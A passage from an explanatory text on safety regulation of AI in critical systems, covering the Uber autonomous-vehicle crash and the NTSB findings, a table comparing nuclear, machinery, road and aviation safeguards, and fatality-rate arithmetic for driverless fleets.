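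√(19.2² − 2 × 7 × 23) ≈ 6.8 meters per second, or about 15 miles per hour

The Uber car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. This simple calculation overstates what real brakes could have done, but it shows how much protection a one-second delay can remove. Uber's software was also designed not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. Instead, it would slow the car gradually and rely on the operator, even though a slower impact is much easier to survive.

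The NTSB identified the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and an inadequate response to their growing complacency. After the crash, Uber restored three safeguards that it had earlier disabled or removed. It removed the one-second suppression, brought back the second operator, and arranged for Volvo's emergency braking to stay on.

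### Why the demands differ

The table compares the three fields with aviation.

| Field | Is there a quick safe state? | Can a conventional device detect the hazard? | What regulators emphasize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection | Shutdown, but cooling must continue | Usually, from temperature, pressure or radiation | Independent and diverse systems, with little credit for AI |
| Machinery | Usually, by stopping | Often, if people can stay outside a marked area | Stopping safely, and outside assessment of self-evolving safety components |
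| Road vehicles | Only after a controlled stop in a suitable place | Sometimes, as with emergency braking | Backups for driving, and a safety argument for the whole vehicle |
| Large aircraft | Only after landing | Depends on the function | No single failure that causes a catastrophe, and limits on AI in Europe |

Nuclear regulators can insist on conventional protection partly because it already works. A simple device can detect an overheating reactor by comparing measurements with a limit, so the plant loses little by not counting AI as a safeguard. For a factory machine, engineers can often change the layout so that a light curtain or fence is enough. Conventional protection is harder to apply to machines that share space with people or must distinguish a hand from the material they are cutting.

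Regulators have less choice with driverless cars on city streets. If they demanded a conventional safeguard against every perception error, they would effectively ban these cars, because no simple device can recognize every cyclist, gate and fallen branch. They accept more reliance on AI partly because the alternative, a human driver, also makes fatal mistakes.

That comparison sets a much looser target than aircraft systems have to meet. The United States has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is roughly one death in 3 million hours of driving, while aircraft rules allow each catastrophic failure condition only about once in a billion flight hours. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 300, although they don't measure quite the same thing.

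Driverless-car companies can therefore learn far more from operating experience. By the rule of three used earlier, about 250 million miles without a death would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than the US average. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that distance in less than two years. The result would apply only to similar roads and weather, and a major software change could make much of the evidence irrelevant.

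Engineers can sometimes change a field's answers to the two questions. For example, if a shuttle travels slowly on a fenced lane, they could require the same conventional protection as for a factory machine. If the operator later removes the fence and raises the speed, that protection may no longer be enough, as with the port truck's scanner at 40 km/h.
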